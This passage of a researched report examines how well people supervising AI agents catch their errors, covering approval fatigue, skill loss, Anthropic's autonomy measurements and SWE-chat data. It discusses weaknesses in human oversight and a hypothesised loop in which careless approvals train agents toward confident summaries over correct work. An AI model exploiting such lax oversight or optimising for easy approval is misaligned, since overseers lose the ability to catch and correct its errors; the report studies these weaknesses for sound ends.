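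People's ratings of their own thoroughness were somewhat more useful than their ratings of their confidence. The 16 people with one success and one failure rated their thoroughness 0.93 points higher, on a five-point scale, when they succeeded. But they gave these ratings afterwards, so finding a defect may have convinced them that they had been thorough.

An employer would therefore learn little about a clerk's catch rate by tracking eye movements or counting clicks. As in the warranty case, it would be more useful to ask which pieces of information the clerk compared.

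### From programming to service work

A service worker who supervises an agent faces much the same problem as these programmers. The work arrives finished and looks plausible, and an automatic check may already have approved it. A green tick beside a refund might mean only that the amount is within the retailer's limit, but the worker may think it means the amount is right.

Programmers have better tools for checking an agent's work than service workers do. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, call software an exception because programs can verify its output and errors surface quickly, whereas in law a qualified practitioner has to assess the work. A programmer can run code on an invented charge and refund and see the result within seconds, but a complaints handler can't send a customer two versions of an apology to find out which one works.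 Service workers may therefore catch fewer errors of judgement than the experiment suggests.

Representatives may catch more errors of fact than the programmers did. The programmers often had to imagine a case that would make the code fail, whereas a representative can compare a refund with an existing receipt. Representatives also handle many similar requests and may learn which mistakes to expect. But a payment or an email is harder to take back than unreleased code.

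Like Le and Kunz's studies, the experiment was short and had far more errors than a working service would, since two thirds of the agent's first attempts were wrong. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and didn't seem to need much effort. The experiment shows that people can look and still miss a defect, but not how their checking would change over months with a reliable agent.

There is little direct evidence from service work so far. In the Alibaba trial, where workers supervised a customer service agent, the researchers measured the quality of service but not the share of the agent's errors that workers caught. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports, from Anthropic's figures for late 2025 and early 2026, that programming accounted for nearly half of agents' use of software tools through the company's public interface,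 and customer service for no more than a few per cent.

### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the problem gets worse with time because "oversight degrades the overseer": people who supervise agents tire of approving requests, get less practice at the work and lose the skills they need to notice errors. This extends Bainbridge's point about plant operators, and they add that poor supervision could also make the agents worse.

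The evidence is much stronger for some parts of this argument than for others.

| Step in the argument | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| People approve less carefully as requests accumulate | Anthropic's testers refused 17% of dangerous commands early on and 5% later | Measured within sessions, by comparing different people |
| People lose skill when AI does their work | Workers' own reports, research on critical thinking and a study of essay writers' brain activity | Partly measured, but not in people supervising agents over time |
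| Less skilled people catch fewer errors | Beginners in *Looks Fine to Me* fixed fewer defects than advanced programmers | Measured as a correlation |
| Careless approvals train agents to produce work that is easy to approve | Mitchell and colleagues' reasoning from related research | Inferred |

The second step has the largest gap in evidence. Mitchell and colleagues cite initial evidence that people who wrote essays with an AI system had reduced connectivity between brain regions. But those people were not supervising an agent, and brain connectivity does not measure how well someone can find errors. Self-reports are more relevant. One person whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment said that their coding skills were "getting rusty" because AI generated everything. However, people can misjudge their own skills, and nobody in that study was retested later.

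Linking the second and third steps also assumes that experienced programmers who stop writing code become like beginners. They may not, because beginners never learned what advanced programmers know, while an experienced programmer may forget details but still recognise a bad design. To test the link, researchers would have to follow experienced workers for months, some using agents and some not, and measure how many planted errors each group caught.

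If skills do fade, it may be because people stop doing the work themselves, not because they supervise AI. Regular practice without AI could then prevent the loss. Like Endsley, Mitchell and colleagues recommend such practice. They also suggest rotating people between assisted and unassisted work.

The last step is plausible but speculative. Developers train many AI systems on human feedback. If tired users approve anything with a confident summary, and a developer treats approval as a sign of good work, training could favour confident summaries over correct work. Mitchell and colleagues call this a "potential" feedback loop and do not document an agent that became worse in this way. Anthropic's test, in which 86% of testers approved a dangerous command, suggests that approvals alone would be a poor training signal.

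Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that search engine users judge a document, while agent users have to authorise actions in a plan that is still unfolding. This difference makes adapting harder, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt.

### Whether experienced users intervene better

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is more hopeful. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with around 750 sessions. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the work between a user's request and the point where the agent stops), compared with 5% for new users.

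Anthropic's interpretation is that experienced users have changed how they supervise, letting the agent work and stepping in when something needs correcting instead of approving every action. If so, a fall in approvals doesn't show that their attention has declined, and they may be directing it where it is more useful.

The figures fit this account, but they don't show that experienced users catch more errors. Some of the rise in interruptions comes from the change in settings, because users who have turned off permission requests can no longer stop a bad command by refusing permission and have to interrupt instead. People also interrupt for many reasons. Anthropic classified 32% of interruptions as supplying missing technical context or corrections, 17% as responses to an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% as coming from users who already had enough help to continue alone.

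The people with 750 sessions may also have differed from the start, since those who found the agent unreliable could have given up earlier. The Decoder points out that even experienced users left more than 90% of turns uninterrupted, but that could be appropriate if the agent was doing well. Among Anthropic's own staff, for example, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

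Independent data show that people can object often and still let errors through. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who agreed to share them. Claude Code users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and criticised or corrected its work after about 46% of turns. They did so about as often when the agent wrote virtually all the code as when they wrote some or all of it themselves.

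But code that agents had written almost entirely introduced 0.47 potential security flaws per 1,000 lines, according to a program that scans for known risks. The figure was 0.15 when people and agents shared the writing and 0.12 when people wrote everything. Agents may have made more such mistakes to begin with, or worked on riskier projects, so Baumann and colleagues' comparison does not isolate the effect of supervision. It does show that frequent objections don't guarantee a high catch rate. A user can easily see that a button is in the wrong place and ask the agent to move it, but miss a security flaw in the button's code.

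*Looks Fine to Me* is the only one of these studies to compare people's experience with agents to the errors they caught, and Dissanayake and colleagues found no association. The result doesn't show that practice with agents makes people better or worse supervisors. With 36 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction.
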